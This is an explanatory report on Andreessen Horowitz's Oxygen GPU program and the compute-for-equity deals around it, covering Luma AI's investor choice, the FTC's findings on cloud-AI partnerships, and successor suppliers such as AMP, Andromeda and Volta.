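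### Luma AI's choice of investor

Luma AI, a startup that makes video-generating models, used a16z's chips and released its Dream Machine generator in June 2024. Its co-founder and chief executive, Amit Jain, said Luma turned down more lucrative terms from other investors because a16z offered GPUs, according to *AI Investors Hoard GPU Power*. That article summarizes Clark's report on Oxygen, which The Information published on July 9, 2024, so the claim rests on one founder's account in one news story. The summary paraphrases Jain and doesn't name the other investors or explain how their terms were better.

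It is still the best evidence available, because Luma apparently gave something up to get the chips. But Jain had reasons to speak well of a16z, which was a major shareholder, and the chips may not have been the only attraction. According to a16z's profile of Midha, he sits on Luma's board and was also an angel investor in the company.

A rough calculation suggests what such a choice can cost. Luma raised $43 million in January 2024, in a round led by a16z. Sacra's *Luma AI* reports that by August 2025 the company was seeking a valuation of $3.2 billion, nearly 13 times its value in early 2024, which puts the earlier valuation at about $250 million. At that price, $43 million buys 17.2 percent of the company. If a rival had offered the same money at a valuation 25 percent higher, Luma would have sold only 13.8 percent. The difference of 3.4 percentage points would be worth about $110 million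 at $3.2 billion, ignoring later dilution. The rival offer is hypothetical, and Jain may have been talking about a different round.

The chips did not make Luma dependent on a16z for long. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that even after the January 2024 round, Luma planned to work on "piecing together its cluster of Nvidia GPUs", so it may never have expected a16z to cover all its needs. Amazon, which sells access to computing hardware, and the chipmaker AMD joined a $90 million round that December. In November 2025 Luma announced a $900 million round, almost six times everything it had raised before. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, led it.

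The money came with a much larger supply of compute. Luma AI's *AGI is multimodal and reality is the dataset of AGI* (2025) describes a partnership with Humain to build a two-gigawatt cluster called Project Halo, starting in early 2026 and finishing in 2028 or 2029. The largest cluster that a16z is known to have planned had 20,000 GPUs. An H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 20,000 of them would draw about 28 megawatts, or one seventieth of Project Halo's power.

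Luma was therefore free to go elsewhere, but it chose Humain, another investor that supplies compute. Luma also became Humain's customer, according to Entrepreneur India's *Luma AI Bags $900 Mn in Series C, Partners with HUMAIN*. Some of Humain's investment will therefore probably return to it as payment for computing. a16z also took part in the round. Its chips had mattered to Luma for a year or two, but the shares it got while chips were scarce do not expire.

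### Who gets to train and who waits

Midha said openly that he wanted to back a few winners. He told Mascarenhas that the market for frontier language models might have room for three closed developers and one or two open ones. He would rather put $120 million and a supply of compute into one company that could lead its category than put $20 million into each of four companies. He also said that a team that was not the best in its field did not need more compute.

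This is good evidence of what he intended, but weaker evidence of what a16z could control. a16z's choices would have mattered most to startups planning very large training runs, which had few other suppliers. Nobody has publicly identified a startup that failed to train a model because a16z refused it chips, and Luma's later funding shows that other suppliers would serve a company at that scale. a16z probably couldn't prevent a startup from training a model, but it could probably decide which startups trained sooner, which matters in a fast-moving market.

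Andreessen Horowitz clearly had to make some startups wait. In an early 2025 interview, Anjney Midha, a VC at the firm, said with a laugh that Oxygen was "overbooked right now" and that he couldn't "allocate enough" (Kowatek's *Mistral board member and a16z VC Anjney Midha says DeepSeek won’t stop*, a repost of a TechCrunch article).

The man who allocated the chips also sat on the boards of companies that wanted them. By September 2025 he was on six boards, including those of Luma and Black Forest Labs, which both sell models that generate visual media. If both had asked for 2,000 GPUs in the same month, he would have had to delay one company he helped govern to supply the other. There is no report that this happened. Cloud companies also have to choose between customers when they are short of chips, but they don't usually have seats on those customers' boards.

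### What cloud companies get from the AI developers they fund

The most detailed evidence about investors that supply compute comes from much larger deals. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, used its legal power to demand internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), a staff report with many passages blacked out, describes the terms of three partnerships. The table shows its public figures.

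| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | What the developer agreed to spend on that company's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had agreed to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. FTC staff called this circular spending and noted that it may reduce what the investor stands to lose. One cloud company wrote internally that it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

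These investors also gained information through their partnerships. At least one saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue, and one said its partnership helped it foresee what AI infrastructure would need over several years. All three cloud companies develop their own models, so they could use this information to compete with the companies they fund.

An investor with a GPU pool could see some of the same things. A startup that asks for 2,000 chips for three months from May reveals how large its next model may be and roughly when training will finish. a16z would already have known much of this about startups where Midha was a director, but the pool also let it see several startups' plans at once. Although a16z did not train competing models, it owned shares in companies that competed with each other. There is no evidence that it passed information between them.

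Midha told Latent Space in 2026 that designers of new AI chips need to know what the next generation of models will look like, because a chip takes about two years to reach manufacturing. Laboratories don't readily share their plans with outsiders. He said he liked helping chip startups gain laboratories' trust, since he had worked with several laboratories from their first days. He was talking about his own role rather than Oxygen, but an investor who knows what many laboratories want from their hardware is useful to hardware makers.

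The cloud deals also made it harder for AI developers to switch providers. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff found signs in its public code that it was still moving them 17 months later. OpenAI had also agreed to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. Amazon's AI chips are available only on Amazon's cloud, so a developer that builds around them has to rewrite software before it can leave.

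Nothing published about Oxygen suggests terms like these. It offered Nvidia chips, which most clouds also rent, and a16z advertised short commitments. Moving to another cloud would still take time and effort, but less than switching to another type of chip.

The three partnerships were also much larger, with investment totaling $24.3 billion, nearly 19 times The Information's estimate for all the generative AI deals a16z had led in the two years to July 2024. Microsoft built OpenAI a supercomputer that no other company could use. FTC staff said their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their findings show what an investor can obtain with enough chips and money, but a16z had far less of both.

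### Fairer access or another gatekeeper

a16z's case is that small companies can compete with large ones only if somebody buys compute on their behalf. Midha and Harris wrote that the firm's goal was to give startups "unfair advantages compared to big tech companies". The FTC report provides some independent support for the problem they described. In 2023, one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed bursts of GPU capacity but "can't commit to long term deals". It also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs.

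Oxygen moved the decision about which startups get GPUs from a cloud company to an investor. A cloud company considers whether a startup can pay, but a16z also considered whether it wanted to own a large part of the startup and whether the founders would sell it that stake. Founders whom a16z turned down, or who preferred another investor, got nothing from the program.

No prominent critic seems to have made this argument about Oxygen by name. The published objections, such as Cahn's, are about the risk of losing money. The closest is a warning quoted in the staff report. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote in 2023 that dominant firms controlling cloud services and computing power could discriminate against rivals, "picking winners and losers". She meant companies far more powerful than a venture firm with several thousand GPUs.

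How much startups outside a16z's portfolio lost depends on who would otherwise have had the chips. Clouds in 2023 favored big customers with long contracts, so most of a16z's GPUs would probably have gone to other large buyers, and few to an outside startup on a six-month contract. In that case, Oxygen made it no harder for outside startups to get chips, but they had to compete with companies that already had them. If a16z instead bought capacity that a smaller cloud would have rented to anyone, outside startups lost access directly. The suppliers' names would help settle which happened, but a16z has not published them.

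Oxygen probably made competition with the largest companies a little fairer for the startups in the program, but it made competition among startups less fair, especially when chips were scarce.

### Whether later programs still favor portfolio companies

On October 24, 2025, Midha told a16z's staff that he was setting up an outside company, AMP, to "provide compute and capital to frontier AI teams" (The Information). He and other investors have since tried several ways of supplying compute to startups, some tied more closely to ownership than others.

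| Supplier | Connection with investors | Who can get compute |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | a16z ran it | a16z's portfolio companies |
| AMP | Has its own investment arm, and a16z is a backer | Portfolio companies at cost, then others if any is left |
| Andromeda | The venture firms NFDG and Paradigm back it | Any customer, with no preference for NFDG's companies |
| Volta | a16z is a shareholder | A broad range of customers, with startups as the main market |

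AMP is the closest to Oxygen. It pools capacity from several clouds and had $1.3 billion of private capital committed by May 2026, according to AMP's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026). The Information reported that Midha had been trying to raise more than $10 billion. He estimated that the 1.2 gigawatts he wanted would require spending about $40 billion on cloud services. AMP expected to have 200 megawatts by the end of 2026, enough for about 140,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, though newer chips use more power.

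Its fact sheet lists six founding members: Periodic Labs, Black Forest Labs, Eleven Labs, Mistral, Arena and Sesame. Midha already had an interest in all six. His a16z profile lists board seats at five of them and a personal investment in the other, Eleven Labs. The profile still describes him as a venture partner at a16z, so the two firms have not fully separated.

Startups can join AMP without selling shares. Members can contribute money, and some may share training data or finished models instead, according to *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’*, a New York Times article carried by The Star. Midha has said that AMP set aside a couple of thousand H100s for nonprofits such as university laboratories, and that he hopes anyone will eventually be able to connect to the grid. Liam Fedus, who runs Periodic Labs, told the Times that the main benefit was collective bargaining, because data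 center operators take a group of buyers more seriously than one startup. His account supports the case for pooling, but he is not a neutral source, because Midha helped create Periodic Labs and was working from its offices three days a week.

In a shortage, priority access matters more than price. AMP supplies its portfolio companies at cost and resells any excess at "a modest profit", according to Sources. By mid-2026 there was no excess. Midha told Latent Space that the spare capacity AMP had expected by the end of the year was "all gone". Founders who had raised billions of dollars were texting him to ask for 50 nodes, or about 400 GPUs at the usual eight per node. A startup outside the portfolio could in principle buy from AMP, but probably not during a shortage.

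Andromeda has moved furthest from its investors. Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs* reports that Friedman and Gross's firm, NFDG, initially committed more than $100 million to the cluster, and that startups it had backed were among the first users. Both men left for Meta in 2025. Andromeda became a separate company, valued at $1.5 billion, and its chief, Wil Moushey, says it will work with anyone and gives NFDG's companies no special treatment. This is the company's own account, and NFDG still has a financial interest in Andromeda. But Andromeda wants to manage up to 100,000 GPUs, which requires far more customers than one investor's portfolio can provide, so it has good reason to treat other customers equally.

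Compute is still not available to every startup. Andromeda found its best market in companies that spend $250 million to $500 million a year on computing, which excludes almost all young companies. Moushey also called access to credit the biggest obstacle in AI. Even if founders no longer have to sell shares to the right investor to get compute, they still have to convince a supplier that their company can pay.

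Volta, the cloud company that a16z backed in August 2026, is an attempt to solve that credit problem. Raghuram and Xu wrote that Big Tech had outbid others for much of the year's short-term supply and called Volta "the neocloud for Little Tech", a16z's term for startups. They did not say that customers must take a16z's money or that a16z's companies will get priority. As a shareholder, a16z profits from any paying customer, so it has less reason to exclude outsiders than it had with Oxygen. It could still ask Volta to favor its companies, but there is no evidence that it has. The largest deal in the announcement is a $10 billion partnership for a single 133-megawatt site in Norway. Raghuram and Xu did not name the partner, so it is too early to tell how much of Volta's capacity small startups will get.

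### Oxygen since Midha's departure

There seems to be no public statement on whether Oxygen is still running. The last clear sign of activity came on October 9, 2025, two weeks before Midha's announcement, when Mascarenhas again mentioned the recent move to several clusters. a16z had just hired Raghu Raghuram, former chief executive of the software company VMware, partly to help founders get compute. Horowitz said at the time that the firm had senior relationships with "all the good chip manufacturers" and with governments planning large data centers.

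Later sources mostly don't mention Oxygen. Raghuram's post about Volta describes almost exactly the problem that Oxygen was meant to solve, but does not mention the program. a16z's $1.1 billion Machine Age Fund, which dates from August 28, 2026, invests in AI hardware and infrastructure companies (SiliconANGLE's *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (2026)). The fund's announcement doesn't mention Oxygen either, and it offers founders help with sales, hiring and marketing, but not GPUs. Midha spoke of Oxygen in the past tense in 2026, but he had left a16z by then and might have done so even if the program was still running.

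In October 2024, Midha and Harris called Oxygen "a pretty core value proposition" that would last as long as AI kept growing. a16z may still be renting chips to its startups without advertising it, as it did before July 2024. Or it may have let the contracts run out and left the work to AMP and Volta, where it can own part of a compute supplier without running one.
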